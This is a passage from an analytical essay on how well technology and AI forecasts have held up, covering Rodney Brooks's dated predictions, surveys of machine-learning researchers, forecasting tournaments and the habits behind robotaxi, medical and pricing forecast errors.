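Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a more favorable conclusion the same year in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, on his blog Cold Takes. He had commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction it could find, and offered readers $5 for each entry they could show was wrong. The scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or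 ambiguous. They also noted how far it departed from conventional wisdom at the time, and whether it concerned only what technology could do or also its effects on the economy or culture. Asimov and Clarke were right roughly half the time, and Heinlein did worse.

Part of the disagreement comes from near misses. Arb put them in the same category as ambiguous predictions, and Karnofsky left that category out. Luu counted them as misses. Suppose 40 of 100 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses. Leaving out the near misses gives a hit rate of 50%, and counting them as misses gives 40%.

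The larger difference is over vague predictions. Arb itself noted that almost none of the writers' predictions included both a year and a measurable result. Luu would have excluded many that Arb marked as clearly right, including a prediction that something "may well" happen.

Karnofsky's method is reasonable for testing whether thoughtful people can predict the general direction of technology decades ahead. For someone who has to plan around a date, such as a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train, Luu's method is the better test.

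### Method, horizon and training

Carie Mullins is an analyst who studied old forecasts for the American government. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), she and her colleagues looked at what makes some forecasts more accurate than others. They took forecasts from published documents and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. They counted a forecast as correct if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. BMW promised in 2016 to have a fully automated car in 2021. Under this rule it would have had until about the end of 2022, and it would still have missed.

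Of the nine features tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than forecasts from judgement, and short horizons did better than long ones. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods predicted the date more accurately. Unlike the robotaxi promises, the forecasts were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early. One likely reason is that Mullins's sample included cautious forecasts in documents few people read, while the robotaxi sample consists of promises that made the news.

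Philip Tetlock's research covered politics and economics, but it had a much stricter design. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on these subjects for a living. They estimated the probabilities of outcomes such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying the same. On average they barely beat someone who gives every outcome equal odds, and they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends will continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst. According to a passage that Luu quotes, accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

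Trained forecasters did better in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. About an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' Brier scores by roughly 10%. Tetlock's team put the best 2% of forecasters into groups, and these "superforecasters" kept their lead in later years. The questions had fixed wording and closing dates, so people rarely disputed the answers. But they closed too soon to show whether training helps with a forecast for 2036.

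Technology may be more predictable than politics. Luu suggests it is easier to judge whether computers will keep getting smaller than to foresee a sudden uprising. The accurate forecasters Luu found mostly had detailed knowledge of their own industry, whereas Tetlock's volunteers usually answered questions outside their fields. But Luu had only a handful of cases.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

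Rodney Brooks is the best-documented sceptic of the period. He had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years when he published his predictions, and had co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. Brooks (2018) dated predictions as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which meant not before 2050, when he would be 95. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date. He based the dates largely on how developed a technology already was. Something nobody had shown in a laboratory was "a long, long way off", while a small change to a product already in wide use could come soon. His self-driving milestones required "viable sustainable businesses", not just demonstrations.

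Every January, Brooks marks his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. The January 2022 scorecard had five accurate predictions, and a later one had 14, with one marked too pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) rejected the pandemic as an excuse for missed dates, arguing that forecasters should allow for unexpected trouble.

Brooks's original post predicted that the first restricted driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2022, but his scorecards since January 2022 give the date as 2021. He says he has not altered the predictions, so the discrepancy is probably a copying error, and it does not change his verdict.

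In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he predicted in 2018 that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. As of January 2026, electric cars' share for 2025 was running below 8.5%.

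He also checked a list of industry leaders' predictions about self-driving cars, which he had saved in 2017. Of the 20 predictions, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by his strict definition of self-driving.

He "certainly did not foresee" the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by January 2026. He also nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about how people priced it. That was sensible, but it means his record covers only the subjects he knows best.

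His warnings outside the tables are harder to score. In his January 2024 update he wrote that there "may" be another AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest) "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). No such winter had come by December 2026, but the warning was too vague to score.

### The mid-2026 review

In the summer of 2026, Brooks closed seven more predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some up to 18 months early. That left 19 open, none due before 2030.

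| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| A major city bans human drivers from a large area | No earlier than 2027 | Accurate |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Accurate |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
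| Robots carry parcels from the van into the house | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | No earlier than 2027 | Accurate |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Too optimistic |

The taxi forecast was the riskiest to close early. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and thought it could not then reach fifty in 2027. Waymo did better than he expected, but it would have to open about 36 more cities in 2027, more than three times its 2026 pace, which looks very unlikely.

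The six predictions he got right were all that something would not happen before a given year. His only resolved prediction that something would happen by a given year was wrong. In the same review, he warned that another prediction of this kind, that some city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, was "in grave danger".

### When a taxi counts as driverless

Critics say that Brooks does well partly by choosing the definitions. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering". The commenter's main example was Brooks's refusal to count Waymo as self-driving because people sometimes help the cars remotely. Another was a prediction about robots that can get around a cluttered home, for which Brooks excluded small four-legged robots partly because they are unsafe near children,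 although the original prediction did not include that condition. Other commenters defended him. One said that companies had changed the meaning of "self-driving", and another said that the four-legged robots charge through clutter instead of going around it.

One of Brooks's predictions shows how much the definition can matter. In 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city, even in a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032. Brooks (2025) admitted that Waymo now had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark the prediction wrong, and it is still open in the 2026 review.

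| What the service must do | Verdict on "no earlier than 2032" |
|---|---|
| Carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat | Wrong, by about eight years |
| Also manage without any remote help | Not yet due |
| Also make money | Not yet due |

Brooks has a better defence than his critics allow, because he ruled out remote operation before Waymo succeeded. In a comment dated January 2019, reprinted in his 2022 scorecard, he wrote that driverless means no human in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". It is arguable whether Waymo breaks that rule, since its remote staff advise the car but do not steer it. His requirement of a sustainable business is even older, and Waymo's losses suggest that the company does not yet meet it.

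In the 2026 review, he replies to his critics that what arrived differs from what people predicted in 2018. Everyone promised cars that would drive themselves, he argues, but Waymo's cars need staff to answer passengers, advise the cars and close doors left open. When events take a form that nobody was promising, he wrote, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions". He calls his comments on such cases "hemming and hawing". He also argues that the difference matters economically, because paying for remote help reduces the saving from removing the driver. That is true in principle, but California's filings suggest that the help takes under 1% of the labour that driving would.

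He relaxed the rule for the 50-city forecast and accepted services with remote help. This was generous, but it did not change the result, because Waymo was far from 50 cities on either definition.

Large language models raise a similar problem. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, among the year's "overhyped stupidities". A year later he wrote that all the candidates, including the transformer design behind these models, seemed to derive from deep learning, and that if nothing else came he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". After ChatGPT became famous, he named language models as the next big thing and marked the prediction accurate. He was right about the timing, and he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would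 be. But language models are deep learning on a larger scale, so the prediction failed by his own 2022 standard.

His five new predictions, for 2026 to 2035, will be even harder to judge. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but he doesn't say how to measure this.

### Why "no earlier than" is easy to meet

A "no earlier than" forecast comes true if nothing happens. Suppose an invention has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the yearly chance is 2%, that rises to 82%. If nobody is working on the invention, the forecast is practically certain to come true. Brooks saw this problem in one of his own forecasts. He had predicted that special freeway lanes for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. None came, but nobody was building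 them. In 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit, and changed his verdict on that forecast to "too optimistic".

The date also affects how informative such a forecast is. In 2018, predicting that people would reach Mars "no earlier than 2019" would have been safe but useless. Brooks's 2032 date for taxis was bold because many companies were promising them by 2021, and it turned out to be his most vulnerable forecast.

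A judge can compare an optimist with a sceptic fairly by using the Brier score to score the probability each gives to the same event happening by the same date. Someone who is 90% sure that a thing will come no earlier than 2028 gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Brooks gave no percentages, so anyone scoring him this way has to assume some, as with Diamandis.

If Brooks was 90% confident in each of the seven predictions he closed in 2026, his score would be (6 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 7, or about 0.12. None of the seven events happened, so an optimist who gave each a 90% chance would score 0.81, much further from the truth. But someone who knew nothing about technology and gave every event a 10% chance would have scored 0.01. Brooks was right to doubt the optimists, but these predictions can't show that he knew more than a person who doubts everything.

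A fair set of questions therefore has to include things that did happen. If the list also includes a driverless taxi service in San Francisco by 2024, a chatbot with over 100 million users by 2024, and 500 Falcon 9 launches by 2026, the person who gives everything a 10% chance scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

Choosing those questions in hindsight would also be unfair, because anyone can now list the surprises. The optimist and the sceptic would each have to write half the questions in advance, and an outsider would have to define "driverless" before the first driverless car arrived.

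## How surveys and tournaments of AI experts turned out

Entrepreneurs who promised robotaxis mostly expected them too soon, and may have a general tendency to expect AI's use in the physical world too early. Over the same years, machine-learning researchers and skilled forecasters seem to have had the opposite tendency in mathematics and language, where AI reached several milestones years or even decades before they expected. Surveys and tournaments are a good test of the experts' tendency because the organisers record every answer in advance, including unremarkable ones that nobody would quote later.

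### The 2016 survey of researchers

In May and June 2016, weeks before Diamandis published his essay, Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of the 352 who replied. The survey asked when AI would be capable of 32 tasks and several occupations. A task counted if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. An occupation counted if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people.

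Each task went to a random group of at least 24 researchers. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and others gave the chance of success within set numbers of years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average reached 50%. If researchers are well calibrated, AI should achieve about half of the tasks before their 50% dates. The size and direction of the gaps between forecast and actual dates across many tasks therefore matter more than one late task.

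| Task or job | 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Early: done by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About on time |
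| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | About three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due, driverless on a few highway routes |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice within ten minutes | 2028 | Close, probably early |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
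| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely done, about 33 years early |

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student scored 90.

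The closest match to the computer-game task is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players face small, unfamiliar games with no instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard one. The 2016 task covered any computer game, including difficult ones, so these scores don't quite show whether AI can do it.

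The journal-theorem task is also hard to score. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). AI has since solved several other famous problems. But the 2016 wording also required the AI to come up with the theorems itself, and people had posed these problems decades earlier.

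These large errors were not yet visible when Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the 32 tasks in February 2023. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9, and gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. Stretching or shrinking all their waiting times by half made the score worse, and shuffling the dates among the tasks worsened it to 0.31. The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right and some idea of which tasks would come first.

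A score of 0.21 is still unimpressive, because forecasting 31% for every task would have scored the same. But nobody could have known in advance that 31% was the best constant forecast, and Levermore's method rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which made their forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

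### How the dates moved

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers the first repeat, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares all three surveys. The last two columns give the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

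| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the first large language models. It then moved 13 years closer in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. A separate survey in 2019 also put human-level AI at about 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 had moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

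The dates for individual tasks changed less. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's analysis, complained that the researchers surveyed in 2022 had put some tasks five years away that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and suspected that the good score for 2016 had been luck.

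The 2023 researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22 years, or about 2045, half the wait that the 2016 group had expected. They expected it to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems.

OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026. About 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another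 Millennium problem. The survey asked for a solution without further human input, so the date on which AI met that condition is arguable, but the date by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance was still about 24 years away.

### Two questions with the same meaning

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to do every task better than people about 70 years before they could do every job, though a machine capable of the first could presumably do the second. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The question about all jobs came after questions about particular ones, which may have made full automation seem harder, and some researchers may have thought it asked when employers would adopt the machines.

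Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task gave answers that implied 17 years, while those who were asked for the chance within a set number of years gave answers that implied 34.

The question about surgeons shows the same effect in the raw answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a median of 30 years, or 2046, among researchers asked when a machine would have an even chance of replacing surgeons. Others were asked for the chance within 50 years, and their median was 50%, which puts the even-odds date at 2066. The published date of 2053 is a compromise between the two. Because the wording of the question moved the date by 20 years, an error of ten years is weak evidence about the researchers' forecasting ability. The 25-year error on the Putnam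 competition is harder to attribute to wording. Wording also doesn't fully explain the change between 2022 and 2023, since even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 37 years from the year before.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems, are easier to check because the score shows how accurate they were. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30, 2022, and in later years. One benchmark, MATH, contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and physics.

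The best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. They had not expected a score around that level until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model reached about 68%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the contest, argues that typical machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse, though nobody had recorded their predictions.

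One contestant replied that Hypermind's interface had limited how wide a range people could enter. A wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but they thought the MATH result would very likely have been a surprise anyway. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on another benchmark, which measures how well image software resists deliberately misleading pictures.

Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. A year of feedback seems to have corrected most of the error, at least for one forecaster on two questions.

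### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. It asked them 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that have since been answered. For the AI questions, the table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened, and for the climate questions, the median forecasts for 2024.

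| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 a kg | $3.50 a kg | $7.50 a kg |
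| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

If each of the four AI results counts as a yes-or-no question, these averages give Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than always saying 50%. The superforecasters' errors about AI were at least as large as the entrepreneurs' errors about self-driving cars, which scored between 0.63 and 0.72, but the superforecasters underestimated progress while the entrepreneurs overestimated it. The AI scores rest on only four questions, all about advances that happened, so anyone who expected every advance would have scored well.

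Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules work well for unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions were about. The no-change rule would have failed badly on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score went from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to clearly beat the trend rule.

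Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to participants' beliefs about the risk of human extinction, so it doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions more than 300 AI researchers, economists, policy staff and people in the industry, along with about 60 superforecasters. Most of its questions are not yet due, but three can already be set against events:

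| Question | Experts' median | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 20% | Solution published September 2026, official recognition pending |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7.3% | About 1% in November 2026 |

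The experts answered the Millennium question in August and September 2025, a year before OpenAI's proof. They also gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises their reasons. Sceptics pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, whereas Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. One expert thought that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Optimists argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers.

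Under the question's rules, though, the sceptics may still be right about 2027. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland had noticed this rule and put the chance at 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. His 2% will almost certainly look very accurate, although AI solved the problem before 2027. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, similarly requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

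The question about software tasks uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly what the experts expected for the end of December. Companies have released stronger models since, so the forecast was probably too low.

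On robotaxis the same panel seems to have erred in the other direction. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, when Waymo was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week. It now gives more than 500,000, which would make the share about 0.9% if total trips have not changed. Reaching the panel's forecast of 7.3% in 2027 would take an eightfold increase. Mayland predicted 2.2%, assuming that the share would double every year because regulation and the need to expand city by city would slow companies down. If Waymo keeps growing at its recent pace, his forecast will be much more accurate than the panel's.

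### Cases that break the pattern

Experts have not always underestimated AI progress in mathematics and language. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. They were looking only a year ahead, and a new OpenAI model had recently raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Their success on FrontierMath is good evidence that people can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead after seeing a jump, but weak evidence about longer-range forecasts.

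Some purely digital abilities also arrived later than experts expected. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II by 2022. In 2019, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked players but could not reliably beat the very best. The forecast was about what a laboratory could do if it tried, and DeepMind moved on to other work, so this may not count as a missed forecast.

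In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and estimated that it would take a year or a year and a half. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution appeared about two months after that period ended. Hassabis's forecast counts as a miss under the rules used for the robotaxi promises, but it was far closer than those of the researchers who had said 2050.

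Entrepreneurs weren't the only people who expected physical technology too soon. Superforecasters with nothing to sell expected 32 times as much carbon capture as companies achieved, and researchers expected machines to do laundry too soon. A financial stake therefore can't be the only reason for these errors. There are exceptions, such as Rodney Brooks's 2032 date for driverless taxis, which looks too late.

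The experts may also have looked better partly because they faced a different kind of question. The mathematics forecasts were mostly about capability, while the robotaxi forecasts were about deployment. Digital products don't always spread quickly either. ChatGPT gained users faster than almost any earlier product, but most pupils who got an AI tutor hardly used it.

Surgery will be a useful test because it is physical, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked only about capability. They gave AI even odds of outperforming surgeons by 2053, whereas Musk expects robots to surpass the best human surgeons by about 2030. If a robot does so in the 2030s, the researchers' forecast will have been too late for a physical skill as well, and they will seem to have underestimated AI's abilities in general.

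## The forecasting habits behind the errors

The five fields produced 36 claims with a verdict. This table sorts them by field and type.

| Field | Capability | Deployment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1 met, 1 partly met, 2 missed | 1 partly met, 5 missed, 3 not yet due | 1 not yet due |
| Diagnosis | 3 partly met, 1 missed | 1 partly met, 1 missed, 1 not yet due | 1 not yet due |
| Surgery | 1 not yet due | 1 missed, 1 not yet due | 1 not yet due |
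| Teaching | 1 partly met, 1 missed | 2 partly met, 1 not yet due | 1 partly met |
| Housing | 1 not yet due | 1 partly met, 1 not yet due | 1 not yet due |
| All five | 1 met, 5 partly met, 4 missed, 2 not yet due | 5 partly met, 7 missed, 7 not yet due | 1 partly met, 4 not yet due |

A few claims could go in more than one column. For instance, Verb Surgical promised a robot that was both cheap and on sale, and that promise counts here as a deployment claim.

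Seven of the 11 misses concern transport, mostly because people in the transport business named early dates. The price column has no misses only because Diamandis, who made all five price claims, allowed up to 20 years. If he had meant ten, his nine open claims would all be misses, and the totals would be 6 of 12 capability claims missed, 10 of 19 deployment claims and 4 of 5 price claims. On that count price looks weakest, while capability and deployment are too close to separate in a sample this small.

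Seven habits may explain the errors. Forecasters treated a demonstration as a product and a task as a whole job. They inferred a product's price from the cost of one input, and expected physical goods to get cheaper the way information had. They left out law, liability and growing demand. They gave no date or measure. Many were also forecasting the success of something they sold.

### Demonstrations and products

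A machine that works in a demonstration, under conditions its builders chose, may not work for strangers every day, as a product must. Musk, Zimmer and the carmakers all expected to get from demonstration to product within about five years, and admirers of the printed houses in Shanghai made a similar leap.

A demonstration can prove little about safety. In the cities covered by Waymo's published comparison, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash (3 / 0.21 ≈ 14) before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. In 1987, a German team led by Ernst Dickmanns demonstrated a computer-driven van that went 12 miles on a public freeway.

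Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people make bad predictions because they jump between four processes that run at different speeds:

- *Research.* A new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, and neural networks took over image recognition only in 2012. Once a technique works, improvements can arrive every six months or so, which makes the whole field seem to move at that speed.
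- *Hype.* An obscure subject can reach the business pages within months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025. A year later, nearly every AI advertisement on them was about agents.
- *Deployment at scale.* Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Computer science students all knew about the free operating system Linux within five years of its start in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012.
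- *Reshaping the economy.* Brooks says that electrification, air travel and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

On this account, the robotaxi forecasters of 2016 saw rapid progress in research and assumed deployment would be just as fast. Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, at a time when no company sold driverless rides to the public.

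Brooks's numbers are rules of thumb from examples he chose, and some look too slow. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and containers had transformed trade between rich countries by the 1980s. When a reader asked whether the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in all his examples had also believed their own time was different. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't answer the question. The best counterexample is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released as a research preview in November 2022. It had about 100 million users within months because people already owned the phones and computers they needed.

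### Tasks and jobs

Most jobs contain many tasks, but some forecasters treated one task as the whole job. Hinton based his view of how many radiologists a country should train on one task, reading scans, which takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Ferreira called software that picked the next exercise a tutor.

Brooks (2017) explains such errors by the habit of inferring general competence from one performance, which works well with people. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether a person can eat one. The same inference failed with the image-labelling software of 2017, which could produce the caption but answer neither question.

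Gans and his co-authors avoided Hinton's error in *Prediction Machines*, a book they wrote after the 2016 conference. They looked at what radiologists do and, without hindsight, listed five roles that people would keep, at least in the short and medium term. These included choosing which image to take and overriding the software when a doctor had information it lacked.

Gans now compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. A canary can die for reasons other than gas, but a living one is good evidence that the air is safe, so he argues that the health of radiology should reassure other workers. This argument works only if nothing else is protecting the canary, but Medicare protects radiologists by requiring a physician to do the final reading.

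Taxi driving is an exception, because a single task makes up most of the job. Once Waymo's software could drive, it replaced most of the driver's work.

### Prices from one input

Diamandis expected cheap operations because a machine would replace an expensive worker. But a free machine can lower a price only by the worker's share of it. If an input makes up a share *s* of the price, the price can fall to one *k*th of its old level only if

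s ≥ 1 − 1/k

Making one input free cuts a price to a fifth only if that input made up 80% of the price, and to a tenth only if it made up 90%. Medicare's payment to the surgeon is a little over a tenth of the bill for removing a gallbladder.

The driver's wage is an even worse guide to whether robotaxis will be cheaper than owning a car, because car owners drive themselves for free. A robotaxi company can save money only by sharing each vehicle among many riders, and that saving has to cover cleaning, remote staff and miles driven without passengers.

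Prices also depend on what buyers will pay. A survey by the fare-comparison company Obi found that riders would pay extra for the novelty of a driverless car, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). A company whose customers will pay extra has little reason to pass on any savings.

The reasoning works for private tutoring. The tutor's time makes up nearly the whole price of a lesson, and schools can buy a chatbot that does some of the same work for about $15 a pupil per year.

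### Information and physical goods

Diamandis expected homes, rides and operations to become cheap in the way that cameras and encyclopedias had.

Even trends in information goods can stop. When Brooks ran a large laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he used to show sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had. The storage doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Customers had stopped asking for more once the device could hold all their music.

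Some physical goods have also become much cheaper. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s as factories made more and more identical panels. Being physical is therefore less of an obstacle to falling prices than being tied to a place, like a plot of land, a hospital or a building site. Cheap panels still did not make household electricity cheap, because panels account for only part of the bill.

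### Law, liability and demand

Hospitals may refuse to use working software if nobody will take the blame for its mistakes, a problem that predates the 2010s. A reader of Brooks's 2017 essay recalled asking the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, around 1990, why hospitals had never adopted Mycin, an early program that advised doctors on infections. Buchanan answered that no one wanted the legal liability.

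Khosla is a partial exception, because in 2012 he made his forecast conditional on the American Medical Association not blocking the technology. He correctly foresaw the obstacle, but he could not tell from that how long it would last.

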